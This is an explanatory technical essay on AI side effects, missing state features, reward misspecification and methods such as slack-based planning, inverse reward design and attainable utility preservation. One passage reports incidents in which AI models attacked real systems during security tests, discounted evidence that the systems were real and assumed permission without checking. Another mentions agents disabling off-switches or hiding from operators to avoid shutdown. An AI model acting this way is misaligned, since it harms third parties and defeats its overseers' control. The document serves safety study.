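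In an invented example, half of a hospital's patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, but the records don't include severity. A drug raises survival from 90% to 95% in mild cases and from 50% to 70% in severe ones, so everyone should receive it. The doctors give it to 10% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones. In the records, 72.5% of treated patients survive, compared with 86% of untreated patients. A system that learns from these averages estimates that the drug lowers survival and never gives it.

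| Policy | Patients who survive |
|---|---|
| Never treat, as learned from the records | 70% |
| Treat half the patients at random | 76.25% |
| The doctors' own choices | 79.25% |
| Treat everyone | 82.5% |

The puddle car without pedestrians in its state learned correct averages. It chose its own actions during training, and those choices couldn't depend on pedestrians, so the mix of empty and occupied pavements was the same whether it drove fast or slowed down. But the doctors' choices depended on severity, which was hidden from the system, so the mix of severities differed between treated and untreated patients. In the formula for Q-learning, the weights P(s | x, a) therefore differ between actions. More records of the same kind would only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong answer, without correcting it.

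Copying the doctors is safer in this example, but the system still does worse than they do. Because it can't see severity, it learns only that doctors treat half of their patients, so it treats half at random. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* reports from earlier work that imitating an expert need not earn a high reward when the expert and learner have different sensors. That earlier work also gives a test, based on a causal diagram, for whether a learner can successfully imitate the expert from the demonstrations.

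If the hospital recorded severity, the system could compare patients who were equally ill. Assigning the drug at random for a time would also work, even without recording severity, because both groups would then contain the same mixture of patients. Survival rates would be 82.5% with the drug and 70% without it. As with the dark rooms, the best action doesn't depend on the missing feature. Leaving it out is harmful because severity affects both who receives the drug and who survives.

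### Evidence that a model discounts

An agent can also have the relevant information and act as if it didn't. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In July, Anthropic first explained this as something close to aliasing, in which a real system and a simulated one look identical to the model. Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. The later assessment withdrew this explanation, partly because of a test on the most serious incident. The researchers showed each output the model had received, without the surrounding context, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to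 be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said the system was real at only about 1% of its steps.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether the output looked real, while the original model was busy with a task. They also used other language models to classify the answers. But the large gap suggests that the observations did distinguish the two situations. Memory would help an agent with a missing feature, but it seems to have hurt here, since the model judged the evidence better without its history.

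Other tests support this conclusion. When the researchers replayed the moment before the model committed to its harmful plan and added stronger signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged far more often that the system might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. Adding a line that explicitly said the target was on the public internet did stop the model from going ahead, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

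Better observations would therefore not have been enough to prevent the behaviour. Anthropic attributes it to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the task, and found no single cause in the model's training. In another incident, the model identified its target as a real company but assumed, without checking, that it was allowed to attack.

The timing of a warning also mattered. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, but in 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder.

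## Side effects that the agent's model leaves out

An agent that plans its actions needs a model of what those actions do. In the planning literature, a programmer usually writes this model for one task and leaves out whatever is irrelevant to that task. The model for a robot that pushes boxes will include the walls, but its designers may not think to include the rug.

Researchers who describe actions in formal logic have named two difficulties behind such gaps. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to succeed. Thielscher, in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, describes these conditions as unlikely to matter but able to stop an action from working. Turning the key starts a car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty or a potato is blocking the tailpipe. The ramification problem is that nobody can list every effect of an action, because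 its direct effects cause further ones. Pushing a box also moves whatever is on top of it and may leave a streak of dirt on the rug.

Thielscher uses a counterexample to show that assuming as few abnormal obstacles as possible isn't enough to solve the qualification problem. Someone tries to put a potato in a car's tailpipe and then turns the key. Either the engine fails to start, or the person failed to insert the potato and the engine runs normally. Each outcome involves one abnormal event, so counting them can't decide between the two. Thielscher solves this by using causality, since the potato would cause the engine to fail but nothing would cause the insertion to fail.

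An effect missing from the agent's model may go unnoticed, whereas a missing condition is often discovered because the action doesn't work. In STRIPS, a common format for planning models, each action has a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false, and all other facts stay the same. If the model includes the rug but doesn't list dirtying it as an effect of pushing a box, the planner will predict that the rug stays clean.

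### Properties that decide the remedy

Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones when an agent operates in the open world. They classify these effects by seven properties, most of which affect the choice of remedy.

| Property | Possible values | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Critical effects usually require a redesign, while an agent in service can learn to reduce milder ones |
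| Reversibility | Reversible or not | Repainting fixes a marked wall, but nothing restores a broken vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or not | If every road to the destination has puddles, someone must decide how much splashing the trip is worth |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Testing is more likely to find common effects |
| Stochasticity | Certain or probabilistic | A robot that scratches the wall on only some of its slips needs more trials to learn the risk |
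| Observability | Full, partial or none | An agent can't learn from conditions that it doesn't detect |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or not | Designers notice a failed task more easily than damage done during a successful one |

An agent can observe an effect without recognising that it is bad. A robot may detect the scratch it made on a wall and still have no reason to avoid making another.

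How often a side effect occurs depends on where people use the system. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman who was sleeping on the floor. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, this problem emerged only after the product reached Asia.

### The cars and the gulls

Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that a negative side effect doesn't prove that an agent has the wrong objective. In Boston, gulls standing in the street stopped autonomous cars. The developers had programmed the cars not to run into obstacles, which is what users want. But the cars' model didn't include the fact that edging forward could startle the birds. The developers solved the problem by adding this information.

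A critic could answer that users want to arrive as well as avoid obstacles. If the car's reward barely counts delay, the car might wait behind the gulls even with perfect knowledge of birds, and the reward would be at fault. The repair, a rule for edging towards birds, suggests that knowledge was the problem, but it isn't conclusive, because such a rule changes the car's behaviour directly, whichever part of the design was defective.

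The critic might also object that a stationary car has failed at its task rather than caused a side effect. The taxonomy includes side effects that prevent the task, but these fit awkwardly with a definition of side effects as effects beyond the intended ones.

The general claim holds even without the gulls. The puddle car with the correct reward was penalised for splashing people, but its state did not include pedestrians. When pedestrians were rare, it always drove fast and so splashed people.

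Saisubramanian and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that an unavoidable side effect doesn't show misalignment if users accept it. Users who accept splashing because every road has puddles have weighed it against the trip. But a car whose reward omits splashing doesn't account for it, and would be just as likely to take a puddled road if a dry one were available.

### Putting the task first and side effects second

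In their 2022 journal paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose a method for agents that start with no knowledge of their side effects. The method keeps the original reward for the task and adds a separate penalty for side effects, so the two can be measured differently, for example in minutes and in cleaning bills. Keeping them separate also means the penalty can't corrupt the part of the model that already works.

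The agent first finds the best expected reward it can get for the task, V*. The user then sets a slack δ, which is the amount of task reward the agent may give up. The agent collects feedback about side effects and trains a model that predicts the penalty in situations it hasn't seen. Finally, it replans by solving

minimise expected penalty, subject to V(π) ≥ V* − δ

where V(π) is the expected task reward of policy π.

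In an invented example, a robot must push a box 10 cells in a straight line, and a diamond-shaped rug of five cells lies in the way. The penalty is 1 for each step and 5 for each rug cell the box crosses.

| Route | Steps | Rug cells crossed | Penalty | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| One cell to the side | 12 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Two cells to the side | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

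With a slack of 3, the robot crosses one corner of the rug. With a slack of 4, it goes all the way round.

The alternative is to add the penalty, multiplied by a weight, to the number of steps. A weight below 0.2 sends the robot straight across, one between 0.2 and 0.4 sends it over the corner, and a higher one sends it round. Most users would find it easier to say they can spare four steps than to choose a weight. But a slack does not depend on how much each extra step achieves. If the user allows 20 extra steps, the robot will use all of them to avoid a single speck of dirt.

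Once the agent knows which actions cause side effects, it can calculate the smallest slack that avoids them. It disables those actions, solves the task again and takes the difference between the two results, which here is 14 − 10 = 4. If no solution remains, the side effects are unavoidable and the user has to choose a slack.

#### The 2022 experiments

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on box pushing and driving, with five versions of each task on a 15-by-15 grid. The penalty for pushing the box was 5 on one type of surface and 10 on another. Driving had a cost of 1 per move at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle incurred a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was nearby and 5 otherwise. The results are averages over 100 trials.

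The researchers simulated several kinds of human feedback, each with its own bias. The agent could ask for the exact penalty of randomly chosen actions or ask a person to approve them. A person could correct the agent as it worked or demonstrate the task. Asking for exact penalties or strict approval greatly reduced side effects after 500 queries, and corrections required less feedback. Demonstrations didn't always help, even in larger numbers, partly because they gave no information about situations the demonstrator never visited. An agent that explored in a simulator also learned to avoid side effects within a reasonable number of episodes.

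Avoiding side effects typically required slack of no more than 15% of the task's cost, so the researchers used 15% in box-pushing tasks where every route crossed a harmful surface. Strict approval worked less well in these tasks because it rejected mild and severe damage alike, so the agent could not choose the lesser harm.

These results apply to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, that always follow from the same action in the same state, and that don't stop the agent from completing the task. For a safety-critical effect, it would be wrong to put the task first.

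#### A slack that the agent can't spend

The planner doesn't apply the slack to the trip as a whole. It gives each state an allowance

η = (1 − γ)δ

and discards any action that falls short of the best one by more than η. This guarantees that the total loss stays within δ even if the agent uses its allowance at every step forever. But with γ at 0.95, the slack of 4 in the rug example becomes an allowance of only 0.2 per state. The first sideways step lengthens the trip by two steps, so the planner discards it and the robot pushes the box straight across the rug.

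Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues demonstrate this flaw in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*. Their robot could protect a rug by wrapping the box at a cost of 5, which the slack of 5 allowed. The older method never wrapped the box, even with perfect information about the side effects, but a planner that applied a single limit to the whole trip did.

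The difference was just as large on 15-by-15 grids. With slacks of 15% to 25%, the older method caused side effects in about 97% of box-pushing runs and all driving runs. The new planner caused none in box pushing at a slack of 20%, though it found no solution at 15%. It caused side effects in 0.05% of driving runs.

These results are hard to reconcile with the large reductions that Saisubramanian and colleagues reported for the older method. The later experiments used a discount rate of 0.99, which gave each state 1% of the slack instead of 5%. But even 5% would rule out most detours on a grid this size, so the implementations may also have differed.

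### Side effects that depend on history

A passenger might not mind if a car drives fast through one puddle, but might object if it does so throughout the trip. The harm then depends on how many puddles the car has already sped through, which a state designed for navigation doesn't record. A fixed penalty for each puddle wouldn't capture this preference.

Srivastava and colleagues add a small memory called a finite-state controller. It has a few nodes and moves between them according to what happens at each step, such as the car driving fast through a puddle with nobody nearby. At the end of the trip, it predicts whether the side effects were absent, mild or severe. The planner combines the current node with the ordinary state, so its plans can take into account the relevant part of the car's history.

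In their box-pushing task, soiling up to 25% of the rug counted as mild and soiling more as severe. A controller with four nodes classified 67% of test runs correctly, and one with eight nodes classified 91%, after training on only 75 examples. Plans made with the larger controller caused no side effects in simulation at a slack of 20%, while the older method caused severe ones in about 95% of runs. In driving, where splashing pedestrians counted as severe, a controller with seven nodes avoided all side effects at a slack of 15%.

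A designer has to supply the high-level features that the controller tracks, such as puddles, pedestrians and speed, because the controller doesn't discover which features matter. It can learn that frequent splashing is worse than occasional splashing, but not that splashing depends on a feature the designer left out.

### Changing the environment

It is sometimes easier to change a robot's environment, for example by moving a rug, than to teach the robot about the rug. Amazon improved the performance of its warehouse robots by covering skylights to reduce glare and repositioning air conditioning units. Saisubramanian and colleagues apply the same idea to side effects in a method they call environment shaping.

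The robot plans its task as usual and shows a person some sample trips. The person estimates the damage and chooses the change with the greatest net benefit:

benefit = reduction in penalty − cost of the change

In the rug example, the straight route incurs a penalty of 15. The journal paper's experiments deduct 0.2 per cell for covering a rug with a protective sheet and 0.4 per cell for removing the rug. For a rug of five cells, the net benefit is 15 − 1 = 14 for the sheet and 15 − 2 = 13 for removal. The robot still takes the 10-step route, and its model does not need to include the rug.

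The robot then replans, because a change can alter its route. If the robot can no longer complete the task within the slack, or the damage hasn't decreased, the person tries another change.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested 24 possible changes to the environment in a box-pushing task, such as moving a vase to a corner or covering the rug. After at most five sample trips, a person could choose a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's plan. Learning from feedback failed in this test because the robot's state didn't include the rug and the experiment allowed no slack.

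A second test used a car that could damage itself and jolt its passengers by driving fast over potholes. The possible changes included filling potholes and lowering speed limits. Considering every change eliminated the side effects after ten sample trips, but considering only four left some damage.

Shaping the environment works even when a side effect would otherwise be unavoidable, as when a rug covers the whole floor. But someone still has to notice the damage and have the authority to change the environment. Most drivers, for example, can't fill in every pothole on their route. A permanent change may also cause problems for other agents or for the same agent's next task.

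### Asking which features the agent may change

An agent can also ask for permission before it causes damage. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, sort state features into those the agent may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. Until the user answers, the agent treats the features it is unsure about as ones it must not change. With the slack method, by contrast, the agent does the task as well as possible and learns about the damage later.

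In their example, a robot must turn off a switch quickly. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes require the robot to open a door, and some also require it to move a box that may contain something fragile. The step counts below are invented.

| Route | Steps | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | 6 | Carpet |
| Past box 1 | 8 | Box 1 and door |
| Past box 2 | 9 | Box 2 and door |
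| Around the boxes | 12 | Door |
| Longest way | 20 | None |

The robot needs to ask about a feature of the building only if the best plan would change that feature under some combination of answers. Zhang and colleagues find these features by starting with the best plan when every change is allowed, then forbidding changes to the features it alters and planning again. A third box and another door don't appear in any of these plans, so the robot can ignore them.

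If the robot can ask about only one feature, Zhang and colleagues recommend the question with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the reward the robot loses by asking that question instead of the best alternative. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids crossing it but would have allowed the robot to open the door. The robot then takes 20 steps instead of 12, a regret of 8. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have allowed it to cross the carpet, a regret of 14. Asking only about a box doesn't help, because the robot would also need permission to open the door. The robot should therefore ask about the carpet. If it can ask about two features, the best pair is the carpet and the door, with a maximum regret of 4.

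Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,500 random layouts with 10 carpets each. Their algorithm found the same questions as an exhaustive search in less time. Its advantage over a simpler method that adds features greedily was greatest when the robot could ask about four of 10 relevant carpets. When it could ask about nearly all of them, the choice of questions mattered little.

Sometimes the robot has no plan that it knows to be safe. In a follow-up paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh look for a way to ask about as few features as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that an agent that stops whenever side effects are unavoidable is no use to someone who would accept a little damage. The objection is fair when the damage is a dirty rug, but a user would want the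 agent to stop if every available plan could injure someone.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Asking takes up people's time, and some agents will have nobody to ask. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) therefore proposes penalizing an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals, which requires no list of harms. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many other goals may also preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers really wanted, which gives them time to correct its reward.

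This method is called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent learns how much of each reward it could obtain. Its reward for an action a in state s is then

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, wait)

where Qᵢ is the most the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i after taking an action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

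Suppose a robot could earn 50 under one auxiliary reward and 30 under another if it waited. Pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck, lowers the first amount to 20 and leaves the second unchanged. The penalty is λ × 30/80. With Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, the robot loses 0.25 of reward. In a small gridworld with such a crate, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to discourage the agent from pushing it into the corner. This supports the idea that the values of very different goals tend to rise and fall together.

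The simple version failed when the agent could disable its own off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it on the next step. The penalty therefore reflects a difference of 1, although staying on instead of shutting down is worth 250. The solution is to compare acting once and then waiting for several steps with only waiting.

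#### Results in SafeLife

The first tests used worlds with dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to fixed rules. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The researchers measured how much it disturbed fragile green patterns, which had no effect on its reward.

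"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" (Turner et al., 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in the game SafeLife. This method penalizes an agent for actions that change how well it could earn an auxiliary reward. The paper used a single auxiliary reward, generated by a neural network that had learned to compress images of the game into one number. It compared the method with training without a penalty, and with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state.

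| Task | Reward compared with ordinary training | Side effects compared with ordinary training | Results of the simple change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% | Few side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns | About equal | About 75% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
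| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

The reward and side effects columns are for attainable utility preservation, and the last column compares the simple penalty with it. In the three static worlds, the simple penalty did well on side effects because the agent caused almost all changes to the green cells. When new cells appeared by themselves, the agent wandered erratically and usually achieved nothing.

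In most of these tests, the agents were trained and tested on the same eight levels. In one task, the researchers also tried giving the agent a new level in every episode. Side effects tended to increase with more varied training, but even the worst settings produced fewer than ordinary training did. The method was sensitive to λ. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, contrary to the earlier gridworld results. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain this, so the theory behind the method is less well supported than its results.

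### When people want the change

The main objection to these penalties is that people use agents to change things. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, quotes a 2016 warning that an agent with a simple penalty for change would also resist natural processes and everyone else's actions. For example, an agent penalized for distance from the starting state could have a reason to stop a clock's hands from moving.

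Penalizing an agent for differences from the world in which it never acted solves the clock problem but creates another. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would otherwise destroy it. Without the robot, the vase would have been destroyed, so the robot can reduce its penalty by collecting the reward and then destroying the vase. Turner and colleagues therefore compare acting with waiting at each step. After the rescue, waiting leaves the vase intact, so the robot has no reason to destroy it.

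This comparison prevents the robot from undoing its own work, but doesn't distinguish the changes people want from those they don't. A robot that repairs a machine is penalised because the repair increases its ability to make things. Turner and colleagues penalise increases in what an agent can achieve as well as decreases, because an agent can increase what it can achieve by hiding from its operators to avoid being shut down. A penalty on decreases alone wouldn't discourage this.

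One suggestion is to start with a large λ, the weight on the side-effect penalty, and reduce it until the agent does something useful. This could work for an agent that is harmless while λ is large. But the right setting depends on the task, because a useful action may limit future options more than a harmful one does. For example, demolishing a condemned building is useful but more drastic than breaking a neighbour's window.

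A better approach is to consider whose options a change affects. Klassen and colleagues point out that a tall robot could put an object on a high shelf and still reach it easily, even though shorter people couldn't. Their planner therefore tries to preserve other agents' ability to achieve their goals.

In one example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches, making those cells impassable to animals. The direct route prevents three possible goals, such as a beaver reaching a tree or a raccoon reaching a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells, and if it chooses them carefully, only one goal remains out of reach. The raccoon can still reach the fountain but has to take a different path, so preserving a goal doesn't always preserve the plan for achieving it.

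Klassen and colleagues compared this approach with minimising the number of changed facts. In the truck example, minimising changes reduced them from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals. In one floor-painting problem, it reduced them from six to two but blocked a goal that ordinary planning had left achievable. Planning to preserve goals blocked no goals in the other 11 problems. It took 14 to 97 seconds per problem, while ordinary planning took about half a second.

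The designers still have to list the goals worth preserving, and a plan that protects those goals may block others. The method also assumes that the other agents act only after the robot has finished, which is rarely true in a shared kitchen. Some harm also leaves people's physical options unchanged. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen et al., 2022) extends the problem to unintended changes in what others know or believe. For example, a robot that tidies away keys may leave their owner looking in the wrong place.

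Asking for permission and preserving other goals both fail if the agent's model lacks the relevant feature. A robot with no concept of a rug can't ask whether it may dirty the rug or predict that doing so will limit anyone's options. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) suggests that planning models learned from data could help, because they may contain many more features than a programmer would write down. But the paper warns that such models may also make people more likely to give incomplete goals.

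## How missing features distort the reward itself

A reward can only score what its inputs describe. The puddle example kept the two defects apart by assuming that the car received a penalty after every splash, even when its state didn't include pedestrians. Often nothing supplies such a penalty. Designers write the reward in terms of the features the agent already has, or the agent learns a reward over those features from people's choices, so anything missing from the features is also missing from the reward.

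### Wishes that depend on the past

Suppose a robot should water a plant at most once. Its state records where it is and what it is holding, but not whether it has already watered the plant. Let r be the reward for watering. Without discounting, the robot earns 0 if it never waters the plant, r if it waters once and 2r if it waters twice. The owner is equally happy with no watering and with one, so r must be 0. But then watering twice also earns 0, so the reward doesn't discourage it. If the designers add one bit to the state to record whether the robot has watered the plant, they can penalise any watering after the first.

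A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. A designer might want to specify a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole sequences of states and actions. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some goals of each kind cannot be captured by any Markov reward. For example, if the state is only an agent's position on a grid, no Markov reward can express that the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. If the state also included the agent's last move, a penalty for turning would express this goal.

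A simple case has two states and two actions. The agent should take a different action in each state, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states. A policy that takes the same action in both states is therefore also optimal, although the designer wanted to exclude it.

For a known, finite environment, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It computes the visit counts of the acceptable policies and of policies that differ from them by one action, then searches for a reward under which the acceptable policies earn more. They tested it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this happened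 more often when the acceptable policies were less similar. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any policy that assigns a fixed action to each state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. The problem arises when the reward must also rank all the other policies correctly. This ranking matters because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also separate better policies from worse ones among those that are imperfect.

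Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can represent several objectives only if the designers' preferences are equivalent to a weighted sum of them. The slack method for side effects sets a threshold for task reward instead of using a weighted sum. In the rug example, a suitable weight on the rug did select each route, but no weight reproduces the method's whole ranking of policies.

Risk aversion is also hard to express in a reward function. A designer may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by giving each additional unit of total reward less value. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount rates of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reshape returns in this way for every possible course of events. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already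 earned, which its state doesn't record.

A third kind of wish is about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In a known building, designers could list the rooms from which a robot can get back and penalise it for entering any other room, but the list would be wrong in another building. Attainable utility preservation avoids this problem by having the agent learn what it could achieve from each state.

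Adding a record of the past to the state would help with some of these wishes, because the reward could then depend on the number of waterings, on turns and on earlier winnings. Abel and colleagues point out that rewards over whole histories are hard to learn because there are so many possible histories. Even a complete history wouldn't let a reward enforce a threshold on average performance, since the record of one run doesn't contain the average over all runs.

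### The designer who never thought of lava

An agent may be able to represent a feature that its designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a designer who tunes a robot's reward in places with grass and dirt paths. The reward makes the robot reach its target quickly and stay off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer gave no penalty, so a robot that follows the reward as written drives straight through it.

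Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. A designer chooses a reward because it produces good behaviour in the places she has in mind, so it reveals her wishes about those places and little about others. They express this as a likelihood:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the list of weights in the proxy reward, w\* is the list of true weights and M̃ is the training environment. ξ is a path the robot takes in M̃ when following the proxy, and φ(ξ) adds up the features along that path, such as the number of grass cells. The term in square brackets is the true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in training. The larger β is, the more reliably the designer picks a good proxy. To turn the expression into a probability, the robot divides it by the total for all the proxies the designer could have written.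 It then uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each possible true reward, given the proxy.

Suppose that in training the robot can reach its target in eight steps over dirt, or in six steps, four of them on grass. Each step reduces the reward by 1. The designer could have written a proxy that subtracts another 1 for each grass cell, which makes the robot take the dirt route, or one that ignores grass, which makes it take the grass route. Suppose she wrote the first, and β is 1.

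If grass truly carries an extra penalty of 1, the dirt route is worth −8 and the grass route −10. The probability that she would write the grass penalty is then e⁻⁸/(e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹⁰), or 88%. If grass is harmless, the routes are worth −8 and −6, and the probability is 12%. A robot that started with even odds should be 88% sure that grass matters after seeing the penalty.

Neither route contains lava, so the true weight on lava is multiplied by zero in all of these calculations. The designer would have been equally likely to write the same proxy whether lava was harmful, harmless or beneficial. The robot's uncertainty about lava therefore stays as it was before training.

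Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it considers three weights (−10, 0 and +10) equally likely for each lava cell, and must choose between a six-step route across two lava cells and a nine-step route around them.

| Route | If lava is −10 | If lava is 0 | If lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −26 | −6 | 14 | −6 | −26 |
| Around it | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

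A robot that maximises the average over possible rewards crosses the lava, because this is the same as planning with a single average reward. It goes around the lava if it compares worst cases instead.

When a robot plans for the worst case, adding the same constant to a feature on every route can change which route it chooses, even though the ranking by average reward stays the same. The robot therefore needs a reference point. The average features of its behaviour in training worked best among the reference points Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried. With this choice, the robot tends to stick to the kinds of ground it crossed in training.

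#### Tests in Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest test, the robot had a separate feature for lava that was always zero in training. In two harder tests, it had no such feature. Instead, each terrain produced 50-dimensional readings from its own distribution, and the designer didn't know that lava existed. In one of these tests, the proxy was a formula fitted to the raw readings from 1,000 examples of safe terrain. In the other, a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy assigned a reward to each label.

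Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the given reward literally. The task was much harder for every method when the robot had to work out rewards from a classifier's labels. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled a lava cell as the target.

The designers were simulated, and their proxies came from a random draw or a fixed recipe. Real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly, and the likelihood formula doesn't account for systematic errors. The method also requires the robot to solve many planning problems, which takes a lot of computation in complex environments. A cautious robot also avoids everything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer about such cases.

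The most important limit is that the robot can only be uncertain about differences it can represent. In the harder tests, nobody had labelled the lava, but its readings still differed from those of grass and dirt. If lava had produced the same readings as dirt, the robot would have crossed it as confidently as it crossed dirt. Similarly, a car whose state omits pedestrians has no weight for them, so it can't consider that this weight might be wrong.

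The reward must also be able to use the differences that the features detect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used rewards that add up weighted features, and they warn that these would probably fail if the features were colours. For example, the target might be yellow, grass green and lava red, with one reward weight each for red, green and blue light. Yellow light is red plus green, so for yellow to score well when green scores badly, red must score even better than yellow. Every reward that fits the training terrain then ranks lava above the target, so even a worst-case planner would head for the lava.

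### Features that always appear together

Another Lavaland test gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test maps, the first sensor gave the same reading for lava as for the target, while the second gave the same reading for lava as for grass. The proxy happened to rely on the first sensor, so a robot that followed the proxy literally could head for the lava. A robot using inverse reward design took into account that a reward based on the second sensor would have fitted the training maps equally well, so it went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

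The designer's proxy shows which features she used, but a system that learns a reward from people's choices has to infer which features they used. Suppose people compare pictures of kitchens that a robot has tidied. They care only whether the dishes are clean, but in every picture clean dishes appear with an empty sink and dirty dishes with a full one. If they choose the clean kitchen 98% of the time, then in the usual model of such choices it is worth about 4 points more than the dirty one. The comparisons don't determine how those 4 points divide between the dishes and the sink.

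Many learning methods are biased toward small weights and would give 2 points to each. Suppose the time spent washing up subtracts 3 points. Under the true reward, washing is worthwhile because it nets 4 − 3 = 1 point. Under the learned reward, washing also nets 1 point, but the robot can get 2 by putting the dirty dishes in a cupboard.

More pictures of the same kind would only confirm the sum. One comparison between clean dishes left in the sink and dirty dishes in a cupboard would show which feature people care about. But if the robot can't tell clean dishes from dirty ones, the sink is the only feature that can explain people's choices, so it gets all 4 points. Leaving out the feature people care about therefore increases the weight on the wrong one. The driving model that learned to brake when its brake light was on made the same mistake, but a mistaken reward can do more damage than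 a mistaken habit because the agent will look for new ways to satisfy it.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches what someone does and infers the reward that would explain it. The system needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's wishes lead to actions. It might assume that people always act optimally. A common alternative is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which better actions are more likely and costly mistakes are rare:

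P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

A feature missing from the observer's description can make good behaviour look like error. Suppose a careful driver slows at puddles only when a pedestrian is there, which happens on 20% of passes. A system that can't detect pedestrians records the driver going fast on 80% of passes and slowing on the rest for no visible reason. With β at 1, the model fits this behaviour by making driving fast worth ln 4, or about 1.4 points, more than slowing. It treats the times the driver slowed to protect someone as mistakes, and an agent that maximises the learned reward always drives fast, even when a pedestrian is there.

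A mistaken behavioural model can mislead the system even if no feature is missing. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how far the inferred reward can then be from the true one, on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. For a wide class of behavioural models, including the common ones, they prove that any error in the assumed discount rate or transition probabilities, however small, can leave the inferred reward at least 0.5 from the true one.

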